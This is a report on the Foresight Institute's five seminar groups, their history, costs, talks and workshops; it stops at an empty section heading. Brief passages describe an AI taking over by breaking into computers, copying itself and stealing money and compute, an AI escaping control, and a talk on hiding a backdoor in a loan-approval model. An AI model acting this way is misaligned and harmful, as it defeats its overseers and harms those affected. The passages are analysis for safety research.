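# Foresight Institute's technical groups: molecular machines, longevity, neurotechnology, computation and space

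## What the technical groups are and how they work

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit in San Francisco that promotes emerging technologies and tries to steer them toward good uses. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James C. Bennett founded it in 1986. Drexler is an engineer who argued that people could one day build objects molecule by molecule. The institute focused mainly on nanotechnology for a long time, and called itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute from 2005 to 2009. It later added biotechnology, brain science, computing and space. Allison Duettmann is its president and chief executive.

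Each of the five fields has a technical group, which is a standing community that meets online, nominally once a month, for a talk by an invited speaker. Foresight Institute now prefers the term "seminar group", and its *Seminar Groups* page lists the five as Secure AI, Longevity Biotechnology, Neurotechnology, Nanotechnology and Space. The Nanotechnology group is the oldest. It was originally called Molecular Machines, after molecules whose parts move in a controlled way and do work.

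Membership in a technical group offers only talks, the chance to question the speaker, and the company of the other members. The groups are easy to confuse with the institute's other programs, partly because the same people take part in several of them. Workshops are held in person over two days. For Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, the staff select 60 participants, who form working groups and finish by presenting project proposals that can compete for the institute's grants. The fellowship, which had 76 fellows in 2023, gives early-career researchers a year of mentoring and introductions. The institute also awards prizes for outstanding work, chiefly in nanotechnology and in computer security that ordinary people can use, and grants to pay for research.

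The groups matter more than they used to for longevity, space and molecular machines. Foresight Institute's *Workshops* page lists events on these fields in 2024, but none devoted to them after that. The later events are about AI or neurotechnology.

### From invitation to subscription

The Foresight Institute moved its programs online when the pandemic began in 2020. It was already holding weekly salons, open talks of the kind it advertised in *Beyond quantum computation*. The Molecular Machines group launched on January 23, 2021, and was more ambitious than a talk series.

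*Molecular Machines*, King's report on that first year, describes an invitational group of scientists, funders and "institutional allies", chaired by James Cooper of the University of Reading. The group held sessions on twelve days between January and August 2021, some with two or three speakers. Most were recorded lectures, but two were open brainstorms. One brainstorm ended with a job notice from PARPA, a private research venture that wanted a full-time manager for a program to build an artificial ribosome (ribosomes are the cell's machines for assembling proteins). Officials from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation explained on the record what their agencies fund. Two further sessions, one on the energy research agency ARPA-E and one on the future of the federal nanotechnology program, were off the record.

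The institute also ran what it called a bountied brainstorm, in which participants posted open-ended questions, answered one another's and voted on the answers. It paid a bounty for each contribution and for the best answers. One participant asked how people would spend $50 million to advance molecular machines.

At that time Foresight had groups in only three technical fields: molecular machines, "Biotech & Health Extension", and computer science, where the group worked on cooperation between humans and AI. A fourth group, Existential Hope, was about imagining good futures. In 2021 the biotech group's work included improving cognition. Two years later that was the subtitle of a separate neurotechnology group, which therefore looks like an offshoot of the biotech group.

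The starting dates of the two younger groups, space and neurotechnology, are less certain. The Foresight Institute's events list for the space group appears to be in reverse chronological order. At the bottom is an off-the-record launch hosted by Creon Levit of the satellite company Planet Labs, and a few entries above it is a talk on the Open Lunar Foundation. Foresight's *Jessy-Kate Schingler* page dates the recording of that talk to July 2022. King's report covers sessions up to late August 2021 and has no space group, so the launch very probably fell between those two dates. The possible range is wider for the neurotechnology group, whose events list puts its launch, with the neuroscientists Randal Koene and Konrad Kording, before a 2022 event in Boston.

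All five series existed by the autumn of 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) calls the monthly seminars "the virtual backbone of our community". The institute told readers of an effective altruism forum that year that people still had to apply to join. It now also asked for donations, offering a place in one group of the donor's choice for $240 a year (Foresight Institute, 2023). Donors of $10,000 or more also got invitations to the workshops and to a private group on extending their own lives. For 2024, the institute stopped referring to donations on its seminar page and invited people to purchase a subscription.

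Foresight Institute's *Seminar group* page still lists a price of $240 a year for a single group, which covers live participation and access to off-the-record sessions. It no longer mentions the brainstorms or the bounties. A scientist who joined in 2021 was, at least on paper, part of a selected team with a program of work, while a subscriber in 2026 is closer to an audience member, though the audience is small enough that anyone can ask a question.

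One group also changed its name, from "Computation: Intelligent Cooperation" to "Secure AI", in the spring or summer of 2025. The old name came from a thesis about how humans and AIs with different goals might keep the peace, and the Foresight Institute was still selling subscriptions under that name in March 2025. The institute's newsletter *New tech tree for secure AI*, from before the end of July 2025, uses the newer phrase. By September, the institute's website menu listed "Secure AI" as a focus area.

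### One meeting

For a talk by the physicist Chiara Marletto to the space group, for example, the institute first posted a listing, *Constructor theory and quantum gravity experiments*, with an abstract, a short biography and a registration form. People without a subscription could request a ticket. The suggested donation was $10, but they could pay what they wanted. The host had to approve each registration. The institute encouraged members to share the link with colleagues outside the group.

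The speaker presents, and then there is normally time for questions. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Seminar Group* page describes the same format, and the wording hardly varies from group to group. The institute either keeps a session off the record, so that only those present hear it, or records it and publishes the video on YouTube and its website. Marletto's session, which was recorded, covered a proposed laboratory test of whether gravity shows quantum effects, an example of how loosely a group can interpret its field.

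Attendance at the meetings is modest. The Foresight Institute's event page lists 76 people for a neurotechnology meeting with the roboticist Josh Bongard. Recordings can reach a much larger audience. The most popular seminar of 2023 had 50,000 views, by the institute's count. A typical talk may draw far fewer, but the figure suggests that the public videos may matter more than the live meetings for spreading an idea.

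Some groups have outside help. 100 Plus Capital has sponsored the longevity group and is named in the listing for Foresight Institute's *The Cochlea as a Window into Aging*. Sonia Arrison, an institute board member, is affiliated with the firm.

### How often the groups meet

Five monthly series would make 60 meetings a year, but Foresight Institute promises "40+" on its *Engage* page, or just over eight per group. For 2023, the institute reported ten seminars each for molecular machines, Intelligent Cooperation, neurotechnology and space, and gave no number for longevity. The groups evidently aim to meet monthly but often fall slightly short.

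The online calendars are a poor guide to which groups are busiest. The Foresight Institute's calendar for the seminar groups, as it stood in May 2026, listed twelve talks, none from Secure AI. An older version, covering September 2024 to March 2025, also listed twelve, again with none from the computation group. A separate calendar of all the institute's events had ten online talks in June 2026. Its entries don't name the groups, so the last column of the table sorts them by subject and, where possible, by the group page on which the recording appears.

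| Group | Seminar calendar, Sept 2024 to March 2025 | Seminar calendar, May 2026 copy | General calendar, June 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Longevity | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Molecular machines | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Neurotechnology | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Intelligent Cooperation / Secure AI | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The AI group was still meeting, although the middle columns alone make it look as if it had stopped. The general calendar lists two talks that the seminar calendar missed, one on secure devices by a speaker who goes by ML Sudo and one on AI for drug discovery by Andrew White. Both speakers also appear in the Secure AI group's recordings.

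The May 2026 list is also not a program for that month. Its entries have no dates, and Marletto's abstract refers to the hundredth anniversary of quantum theory, which physicists celebrated in 2025. Recordings of her talk and another on the list, about self-replicating robots, are already on Foresight Institute's *Space Seminar Group* page. A calendar copy like this is evidence that certain talks were offered at some point, but not of how often a group meets, who came, or what happened in sessions that staff advertised elsewhere.

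### What the groups are supposed to produce

In its tax filing for 2023, the Foresight Institute describes the groups as "year-long strategy groups" that should develop concrete projects on the basic problems of each field, ready for governments, philanthropists or investors to fund. It reported spending about $2.3 million on all its technology programs that year, plus $22,300 on fellowships and prizes.

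The $2.3 million covers both the groups and the in-person workshops, and the filing does not break it down. The groups' share may well be small, since a Zoom talk costs little. Subscriptions can't be paying for much of the total, because raising $2.3 million at $240 each would take more than 9,500 subscribers.

The work that can be traced to the groups themselves is mostly talks and summaries. The most substantial product from the early period is a table of molecular devices that covers more than 70 journal articles, with a diagram and a summary for each. It was meant to help chemists catch up on neighboring work and perhaps combine parts from different labs. Shawn Douglas of the University of California, San Francisco, told the institute that such lists help when a new member joins his lab and when the lab is writing a paper. The table is useful to a scattered field, but it is some way short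 of a fundable project.

Project proposals come from the workshops. The July 2023 workshop on cryptography, security and AI produced seven, and the institute gave development grants to the best proposals at that year's longevity workshop. The monthly talks may help indirectly by bringing together people who later write a proposal at a workshop. For instance, Adam Marblestone and Ben Reinhardt led the brainstorm on artificial ribosomes in 2021 and then chaired the molecular machines workshop in 2023, though they might well have chaired the workshop without having led the brainstorm.

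Nearly all of these figures come from the institute, and they measure activity, such as the number of talks and views. An outside funder evaluating the groups would also need to know which collaborations began in a seminar, which of those got money, and whether they would have happened anyway.

### Differential technology development

In her preface to King's report, Duettmann explains why one organization runs groups on subjects as far apart as aging and rockets. She writes that, besides working on existential risks directly, a relatively neglected option is to support "differential technology development in areas that make great futures more likely".

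Differential technology development means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive first. If a defense arrives five years after the dangerous capability it counters, the world is exposed for five years. Research that brings both forward by two years makes the exposure start sooner without shortening it. To shorten it, research must bring the defense forward by more than the danger.

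Kevin Esvelt's 2023 seminar for the Intelligent Cooperation group, on securing the world's DNA synthesis, covered a case of this kind. Companies make DNA to order. Cheaper synthesis helps vaccine labs but also anyone who wants to build a dangerous virus, so making it cheaper has no clear protective effect by itself. A system that checks each order for dangerous sequences helps everyone else much more than it helps an attacker, and it is most valuable if it is in place before synthesis becomes cheap and common.

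However, many projects resemble the synthesis machine more than the screening system. Better tools for arranging atoms, or for reading from and writing to the brain, could be used for good or harm, so anyone who calls them differential has to explain why they would help the good uses more. Duettmann's phrase about great futures is also looser than the definition. A longer healthy life is desirable, but a longevity drug doesn't obviously defend anybody against a dangerous technology. The principle therefore supports some of the groups' work strongly and the rest rather weakly.

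### Three kinds of bearing on AI safety

The same care is needed in judging whether work bears on AI safety, because AI now comes up in all five fields and a mention of it is little evidence of relevance. Work bears directly on AI safety if it is about making AI systems safe or secure. One example is Daniel Benarroch's talk to the Secure AI group on how to hold AI agents accountable for what they do.

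Work has a conditional bearing on AI safety if it helps only when some further argument holds. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology* page lists "neuro-inspired AI safety" among the field's applications, and the institute has called neurotechnology a possible defense strategy against AI. But a better brain scanner would make AI safer only if it led to some further technology, and if that technology arrived before the AI systems it is meant to help with and favored safety more than building stronger AI. Each step is open to dispute, and if any of them fails, the scanner still advances neuroscience but has no effect on AI risk.

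Finally, the bearing is incidental if AI is only a tool or a topic of discussion. White's seminar on training reasoning models for drug discovery is an example, even though it took place in the Secure AI group. A group's name is therefore a poor guide, and each talk and project has to be classified separately.

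## Molecular machines, longevity and space

The molecular machines that gave the oldest group its first name also exist in nature. Muscles contract using one, a protein called myosin that pulls on neighboring filaments. Such machines are hard to build because heat keeps everything at that scale in random motion. Living cells use ratchets, which let a random jolt move a part forward but not back, and many chemists now copy these ratchets.

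Speakers at the Molecular Machines group in 2021 described several families of artificial machine. In a rotaxane, a ring-shaped molecule encircles a rod and can slide along it. Other molecules rotate when light hits them. Nicolas Giuseppone of the University of Strasbourg has linked many such parts into polymers, so that their movements add up to a contraction, as in muscle. In DNA origami, many short strands of DNA fold a long one into a chosen shape. David Baker of the University of Washington uses deep learning to design proteins from scratch. His software generates a shape and a chain of amino acids that should fold into it.

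Drexler proposed a more ambitious machine, an assembler that would hold a reactive atom or molecule on the tip of a tool, move it to a chosen spot, press it into place if necessary, and keep it from bonding anywhere else. With new instructions, the same assembler would build a different object, whereas most of the chemists' machines can do only the job their structure allows.

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by controlling where individual atoms or molecular parts bond. The term covers both Drexler's assembler and methods in which molecules arrange themselves. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) states that the atom-positioning tool "remains unrealized several decades later".

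### Smalley's objection and Leigh's complaint

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering soccer-ball-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that no such assembler could work. In a chemical reaction, he wrote, the position of each atom depends on all the others nearby, so the machine would need many "fingers" to control them at once. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, there isn't room for enough of them in a space about a nanometer across. An atom would also tend to stick to the finger that carried it, so the machine often couldn't release it in the right place.

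Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions need only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tip brings the other. They agreed that sticking would spoil some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would spoil all of them. They also pointed to the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a set order and has neither problem.

By the end of 2003 Smalley had accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he now objected that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that biology has never made steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because holding the reactants in position would prevent most unwanted reactions.

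The ribosome is a good counterexample to the claim that fat and sticky fingers rule out every assembler, but it isn't evidence that a dry machine could build diamond or steel. Work with scanning tunneling microscopes, whose fine tips can sense and move single atoms, supports Drexler's case a little more. King reports that Tina Kaarsberg of the US Department of Energy told the group about a project that uses one to place foreign atoms on silicon for electronics. The project demonstrates atomic control of a dry material, but it is far from a general-purpose factory.

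In King's paraphrase, David Leigh, a chemist at the University of Manchester, told the group in February 2021 that nanotechnology had lost its way in the 1990s through over-complex ideas of fabrication. This was a pointed criticism to make at an institute that Drexler co-founded. Leigh wasn't against programmable synthesis, though. In the same talk he described a molecular machine that can make different stereoisomers (molecules with the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space) on command. He was probably objecting that people had planned factories before anyone had a working tool. He expected a truly valuable application to take at least 15 years, until 2036 or later.

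### Two devices from the 2021 talks

William Shih of Harvard wants to detect a single molecule, such as a piece of DNA from a virus, by making it trigger the growth of a much larger structure. DNA origami can't do this alone, because it works only for structures under about 100 nanometers. Shih's method, which King summarizes, has two stages.

In the first, a chemical process recognizes the target sequence and converts it into an artificial record that Shih calls a nano-bean. The nano-bean then acts as the seed for a "beanstalk", a woven ribbon of DNA. Where two strands of the ribbon cross, they bind over only three or four base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), which is too weak a bond to last. But the seed holds several strands side by side, so a new strand can cross all of them at once and stay attached. The new strands provide crossings for the next ones, and the ribbon grows until it is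 large enough to detect easily. Shih calls this crisscross growth, and it can amplify the signal billions of times.

The method is selective because each grip is weak. If each crossing makes a strand stay ten times longer, a strand with one crossing still falls off almost immediately, while a strand with eight stays 100 million times longer than it would with none. Without a seed, several strands would have to meet in the right arrangement by chance, which hardly ever happens. The method can still produce a false alarm if the first stage makes a nano-bean by mistake, because the second stage would amplify it like any other.

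Raymond Astumian of the University of Maine proposed a machine that makes a chemical bond by force. Two rings sit on a rod, one carrying molecule A and the other molecule B. Adding or removing electrons changes where the rings tend to sit on the rod. In one phase of the cycle, the rings move toward each other and press A against B until they bond. The process would run at room temperature in a single vessel.

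Smalley had written that chemists can't make two molecules react properly just by pushing them together, and the unsolved problems on Astumian's list are a milder version of that objection. The device fails if two A rings end up on the same rod. It also fails if the rings turn on the rod or their cargo turns on the rings, since the molecules then meet at the wrong angle. Chemists can work on each of these hard problems separately.

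### From a brainstorm to six proposals

The group collected ideas through a table of devices and a brainstorm with bounties, but neither committed anyone to build anything. The brainstorm's questions included whether existing silica technology could help make the first diamond-like structures and what the field focuses on too much.

The proposal for an artificial ribosome lasted longer. At the July 2021 session, Marblestone and Reinhardt argued that the field needed a concrete common goal and should start with the ribosome, because it already combines several mechanisms into one productive system. An artificial version might avoid biology's limits, such as the need for a large scaffold around a small working part.

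Participants in the annual workshops then turned such ideas into proposals. At the 2022 workshop, they voted a project on blood clotting first and "Molecular Additive Manufacturing" second. Some of the proposals were already under development, according to Foresight Institute's *Designing Molecular Machines Workshop Report* (2022).

In September 2023 about 60 researchers met in San Francisco and worked out six designs. Most of the designs involve placing self-assembled blocks a few nanometers across instead of single atoms. Chemists can design a block to bond only with certain others, which they can't do with an atom. Blocks also tolerate less exact positioning, so they can be assembled in liquid at room temperature. The table is based on the Foresight Institute report, which Tad Hogg of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing summarized for the participants.

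| Proposal | How it would place the parts | What it still needed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular printer | A probe carries each block to its place, or activates the spot where it should bond | A demonstration that chemists can make and place the blocks |
| Molecular breadboard | Blocks attach to an open DNA frame, which folds and brings them together | A frame both rigid and foldable, and a product worth more than the DNA |
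| Molecular legos | Protein blocks flow over a surface, one type at a time, and find their own places | A library of proteins that bind only where they should |
| Microscope assembly | A fine tip picks up flat-faced blocks and sets them down | A way to lift a block without breaking it |
| DNA backbone | Proteins attach to a hinged DNA chain, whose hinges then close | Money for a demonstration |
| Artificial ribosome | A ring moves along a coded strand and builds a matching chain | A way to write the new chain, among much else |

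Shih's crisscross DNA is also a possible breadboard, with attachment points 14 nanometers apart. Shih helped develop that design. A breadboard cycle would take minutes to hours, but trillions of blocks could assemble in parallel, whereas a printer adds one block at a time. The idea was still at an early stage, and Hogg asked, for example, how blocks would bond in the direction in which the frame doesn't contract and how anyone would separate the product from the frame.

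Five chemists from European universities proposed a design for an artificial ribosome. A ring-shaped molecule threads onto a strand that carries a message in a two-letter chemical code. The ring forms a different reversible bond with each of the two letters. That bond activates the matching building block, a ruthenium catalyst on the ring adds the block to a growing chain, and the ring moves on. Chemists have already built molecular pumps that drive rings in one direction along a thread. Building the chain is probably the hardest part. The team left out error correction and folding, though it called both essential, and said the whole task was beyond current nanotechnology.

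The backbone team was the most confident, and wrote that a convincing demonstration "could begin very soon, if funding were available".

On October 4, 2024, Drexler presented MSEP.one, free software for designing and simulating molecular machine systems, and a two-day workshop followed, according to Foresight Institute (2024). The workshop's chair, Jeremy Barton, wanted a roadmap for the field and an institution to carry it out. In its *october 2024 newsletter* (2024), Foresight Institute promised a comprehensive report "soon". Its *Jeremy Barton* page has recordings, dated November 2024 and March 2025, of Barton speaking about the roadmap and about "the path to functional nanomachines".

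Two years later, Foresight Institute's *AI-first science*, part of its 2026 call for grant proposals, described nanotechnology as stuck because it crosses too many disciplines for universities and is too early for investors. It said that the building blocks exist, but that what would combine them into working machines "is still missing". The workshops had described that gap in detail but evidently had not closed it.

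### AI as a designer of molecules

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler paired nanotechnology with AI that would design it. The 2026 call returns to that pairing as "automated nanotechnology". The Foresight Institute wants AI tools that design and simulate nanomachines, and automated systems that make a structure, measure it and correct the next attempt. It also welcomes "defensive applications and safety frameworks for advanced nanotechnology".

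One criterion for all applicants is reducing existential risk from AI, but the institute explains how its science would do that only for brain emulation, not for nanotechnology or longevity. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the page for the whole call, describes the science it will fund as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". On that account, safe AI comes first and better nanotechnology follows. A grant for a nanomachine simulator may be a good use of money, but it does not contribute to AI safety. Applications closed on October 31, 2026, and the review takes about three months, so the institute has probably not yet chosen the projects.

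The case for the safety frameworks is stronger. If AI systems learn to design general-purpose molecular factories, a person who misuses such a system, or a system that escapes control, could do more damage. Rules and defenses put in place before the factories exist would limit that damage. But they help only if the factories are possible, and progress toward the factories creates the hazard. The same funding call supports both the safety frameworks and work toward the factories, and most of its examples are about building.

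AI-designed proteins are a more immediate example, because they already exist. Baker told the group that his methods could take a protein vaccine to clinical trials within two weeks, fast enough to help against a deliberate biological attack. He also hoped for a single flu shot that would protect people for life. But software that can design a protein to attach to a chosen target in the body could also help someone design a toxin. Raghav Sehgal discussed this dilemma in his talk *Bio-AI Models: Longevity or Weapon* at the institute's 2025 conference.

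Research on preventing the misuse of such software would bear directly on AI safety, but using the software to design better proteins or vaccines does not. A vaccine may still protect people if someone else misuses the software. Baker's 2021 talk was about design, so it is relevant to biosecurity, and to AI safety only if faster vaccine development keeps pace with AI-assisted weapons.

### Longevity: clocks, insurance and replacement

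A person who tests a drug against aging can't wait 40 years to see who lives longer, so researchers want a measurement that responds sooner. Many of them use clocks based on DNA methylation. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to particular sites on their DNA, and the pattern changes with age. A simple clock adds up the readings:

predicted age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + bₙmₙ

Here m₁ is the share of DNA copies in the sample that have a tag at site 1, and so on. Researchers take samples from people whose ages they know and choose the weights b so that the predictions are as close as possible to the real ages. If the clock estimates a 50-year-old's age as 56, they may conclude that the person is aging fast.

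Varun Dwaraka's 2023 seminar was about the flaws in this method. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, clocks have limited precision, some don't respond to interventions that other evidence has validated, and changes in immune cells confuse the readings. A clock can fail to respond to an effective treatment because training on calendar age favors sites that track the passage of time, whether or not they relate to health. A treatment can improve health without changing those sites. A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless for testing a drug, because no drug can change calendar age.

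Immune cells distort the clocks for a different reason. Blood contains several kinds, each with its own pattern of tags, so an infection can change the mixture and alter the clock's reading even though no cell has become older or younger. The title of Dwaraka's talk, about moving "beyond" clocks based on chronological age, suggests training them on something closer to health, such as later illness or death. That would help, but researchers would still have to show that a drug that changes the new clock's reading also makes people live longer or better.

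Insurers need the same evidence. Eric Hargan, a former US deputy health secretary, spoke to the group about how American insurers evaluate new treatments and what that means for longevity. Insurers mostly pay to treat diagnosed diseases, and aging isn't one. The savings from a preventive treatment may also come decades later, when the patient has a different insurer or has moved to Medicare, the public program for older people. A trustworthy clock could show the benefit sooner, but insurers have good reason to ignore the clocks while their results conflict with other evidence.

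Replacement avoids much of this difficulty. *Less Talk, More Work*, an article on the news site Lifespan.io about a 2024 longevity workshop, says replacement bypasses the complexity of aging "by swapping old for young tissue". A surgeon who replaces a failing organ doesn't need to know every way the old one deteriorated. The group's calendar in May 2026 included talks by Kris Borer on replacement technology for "radical life extension" and by Wesley Clawson on training tissue through "virtual embodiment". Judging by its title, Clawson's talk concerned living tissue that learns from a simulated environment, and it may have had little to do with transplants.

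The 2026 call covers everything from small patches of cells to whole organs "or even parts of the brain". Replacing the brain all at once would presumably replace the person, so the Foresight Institute includes "progressive replacement" among its examples. It also wants proposals on biostasis, which means preserving organs or whole people so that doctors can revive them later.

None of this work makes AI safer. The institute funds it because it thinks longevity may become easy if the arrival of highly capable AI goes well, and it wants people alive today to survive to benefit. In October 2024, its list of areas for AI safety grants did not include longevity, nanotechnology or space. Foresight Institute's *Fund the science and technology of the future* now lists all three as fields that the AI safety grants can support. The broader list is not evidence that the work has become more relevant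 to AI safety.

### Andrew Critch and the biotech group

Andrew Critch, a part-time AI researcher at Berkeley who has worked on the control of AI since 2012, was due to speak to the longevity group on September 24, 2024. Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch* event page gives no topic, only his name and the group's usual description. He may have talked about AI risk, his health company or something else, so his appearance is not strong evidence of a link between the group and work on AI control.

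His views at the time are much clearer from *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), which he published eighteen days later. In it, he put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of that to losing control of one of the first very capable systems. He attributed the other 50 to a slower process in which companies automate mining, manufacturing and freight until the economy no longer needs people, and some people accept this.

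To prevent the slower disaster, Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve humans and not machines, especially health care. A profitable health industry has a commercial interest in keeping people alive and can press governments for policies that do so. He also thinks health care is a good place to work out what alignment means in practice, since an AI that helps patients must respect their consent and their freedom to choose. He runs a health company and lists it among his reasons.

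The argument has weak points. Health companies would have to keep their political influence while much richer industries stopped depending on people. More AI in medicine could also strengthen the AI industry, though Critch replies that good uses of present models reduce the temptation to rush toward stronger ones. Even if he is right, his case is for health care as an industry, and he mentions research on aging only as something he hopes his company might begin between 2027 and 2030. The longevity group therefore has at most a conditional link to AI safety, and that link rests on Critch's essay because the group's own program doesn't argue for it.

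### Space

The space group's subjects range from law to engineering. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, but lawyers disagree about what a company may own there. A 2015 US law lets American companies keep what they extract but doesn't give them the ground, so a firm that finds ice in a lunar crater may own the water it removes and still have no clear right to keep rivals out of the crater. The 2022 talk on the Open Lunar Foundation, a nonprofit that works on rules for cooperation on the Moon, belongs to this debate. Zach Weinersmith's appearance, scheduled for December 2024, probably does too, since he co-wrote *A City on Mars*, a skeptical book about space settlement and its laws.

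Planetary defense means finding asteroids that could hit Earth and pushing them off course. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Astronomers measured the change by timing how the pair's light dimmed as one body passed in front of the other. Such work needs many observations from different places, so amateurs with good telescopes can help. Arushi Nath spoke to the group about this kind of citizen science. Planetary defense is the best example of a protective technology among the group's subjects, though it doesn't protect people from AI.

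Brad Templeton's seminar was on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilizations in such a large and old universe. One explanation he discussed is the "dark forest" theory, in which civilizations hide because they can't be sure whether distant neighbors are peaceful, and perhaps attack any that don't hide. Messages take years to arrive, so by the time a civilization learns whether a neighbor is peaceful, that neighbor may have become strong enough to destroy it. The theory's weakness is that it requires nearly every civilization to hide successfully, since others could detect even one survivor that didn't. The same distrust can arise between countries or between AI systems, but the Foresight Institute presented the talk as one about aliens.

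Ulys Sorok's talk was about general-purpose robots that could copy themselves and so "make humanity galactic" in this century. People would have to launch only one robot. If it and every copy built one new robot a year, there would be more than a billion after 30 years. Smalley similarly calculated that one assembler working alone would need millions of years to produce a useful amount of material, so Drexler's idea also depended on machines that copy themselves. Robots that reproduced without human help, far from Earth and under the control of AI, would be very hard to recall if something went wrong. Research on how to stop them would be relevant to AI safety, but judging by its title on the Foresight Institute calendar, the talk was about how to make them independent.

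## Intelligent Cooperation and Secure AI

Mark Miller, chief scientist of the software company Agoric, opened the AI group in 2021 with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. In *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, they told members that the monthly talks would follow the chapters of a book they were drafting. The draft became *Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022). In *Gaming the Future* (2024), Duettmann introduced a simplified online edition, partly to give the background to the institute's AI grants.

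They argue that AI will arrive as many specialized systems, each pursuing its goals among other agents with their own goals. Because property, contracts and secure computing already let people cooperate without sharing values, they conclude that people can extend those tools to AIs. If the argument works, nobody has to decide which values a superhuman machine should have, a question philosophers haven't settled even for humans. It would be enough that the machine can't achieve its goals by force or theft.

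### Many systems or one

Miller told the group that companies were building many AI systems for particular tasks, in a society that was adapting to them, and that this was quite different from what people who worry about AI risk tend to picture. As those systems became more intelligent, each would be in the position people are already in, trying to get things done in a world that other agents mostly shape.

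The obvious objection is that one AI system may come to dominate the rest. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how an AI might do this by breaking into insecure computers, copying itself across them, and using stolen money and computing power to get further ahead. Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the book's chapter on AI, offers several replies. Specialists may outcompete a generalist because they are closer to the knowledge each job needs. Many AIs can restrain one, much as the US Constitution sets institutions against each other to prevent tyranny. And a race toward a single dominant AI is dangerous before anyone wins it, because a nuclear power that expects a rival to take over the world with such an AI has a reason to attack first, even if that AI is impossible to build.

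The last reply gives a good reason to avoid a dominant AI but no evidence that people will avoid one. The first is weaker now because the leading models of 2026 are generalists. The thesis can still hold without specialization, though, because it depends on there being several rivals of similar strength. Its proponents concede that the convention of voluntary dealing can collapse if one entity grows until the rest of the world isn't much bigger than it is.

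### What a contract changes

People with incompatible values have made peace before. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, cites the Peace of Westphalia, which ended a thirty-year religious war in 1648 by letting each state decide religious practice within its borders. Property works similarly by settling who may use what without asking permission. Contracts then let owners make deals.

The deals that matter most to the thesis are Pareto-preferred, which Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW* defines as making at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Suppose Alice has useful data, Bob has a useful algorithm, and each starts with 10 points. Sharing takes 4 points from the owner and gives the other person 8. If both share, each ends with 10 − 4 + 8 = 14. The last column adds a contract under which each deposits 5 points with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who fails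 to share.

| Who shares | Alice, Bob without a contract | Alice, Bob with the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 14, 14 | 14, 14 |
| Only Alice | 6, 18 | 6, 13 |
| Only Bob | 18, 6 | 13, 6 |
| Neither | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |

Going from 10 each to 14 each is Pareto-preferred because both people gain. Going from 10 each to 6 for Alice and 18 for the other person is not, because Alice loses, even though the total rises from 20 to 24.

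Without the contract, Alice and Bob both hold back. If Bob shares, Alice gets 14 points by sharing and 18 by holding back. If he doesn't, she gets 6 by sharing and 10 by holding back. Holding back gains her 4 points in both cases, and Bob faces the same choice. With the deposit, each loses 5 points for holding back, so sharing becomes the better choice whatever the other does, without either caring more about the other.

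Miller also warned the group about the lopsided outcomes. According to King's summary of Miller's talk in *INTELLIGENT COOPERATION*, each side may expect the other to fight for its own preferred outcome, and so attack first. Political theorists call this a Hobbesian trap.

AI agents might make such deals without a third party. In the book's example, Alice's agent is programmed to hand over her work as soon as Bob's arrives, and Bob's agent has a matching instruction. Both programs are public, so each side can check what the other will do. Research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that agents able to read each other's code might cooperate where cooperation would not normally be expected. The book also describes the danger that AIs able to commit themselves this firmly might cooperate better than humans can, and leave humans behind.

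### seL4, a kernel with a proof

An agent that can break into the computer holding a deposit can take the money and ignore the contract. Miller complained in 2021 that the world's software is "insecurable". He said engineers have known since the 1970s how to build secure systems, but the market rewards functionality, not security.

His group's model of something better is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small piece of software that sits between the hardware and everything else and controls what each program can reach. In most operating systems, a program runs with all its user's permissions, so one that only has to sort a list could delete every file the user owns. Under seL4, a program holds capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens for particular resources. The sorting program gets a token only for the list, so an attacker who takes over the program can reach only the list.

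In *SeL4*, Gernot Heiser, who founded the research group that created the seL4 kernel, explained to the members how its proof runs from an abstract model of what the kernel should do, through its C code, to the binary code that the processor runs. Further proofs show that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. A computer checks every step, and by 2021 the proof had passed a million lines. According to Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, the original version had 8,500 lines of code and 165,000 lines of hand-written proof, and took 11 person-years of work. That is about 19 lines of proof per line of code, so nobody is likely to verify a whole operating system this way by hand.

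According to *5 uphold voluntarism digital defense*, the book's chapter on computer security, a team of professional attackers also tried to break seL4 and made no progress toward finding an exploitable flaw. A proof and an attack catch different mistakes, so passing both is strong evidence of seL4's security.

The proof assumes, however, that nobody tampered with the hardware at the factory. It also covers only the kernel, so a program with a legitimate token for medical records can still leak them. A secure computer also cannot fix a bad model. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) summarizes a talk by Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford on back doors. Someone training a model to judge loan applications, for example, could hide a back door in training choices that look random, so that a secret change to an application would get it approved. seL4 could block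 that model's access to other people's files, but the back door would still work.

### Contracts with gaps

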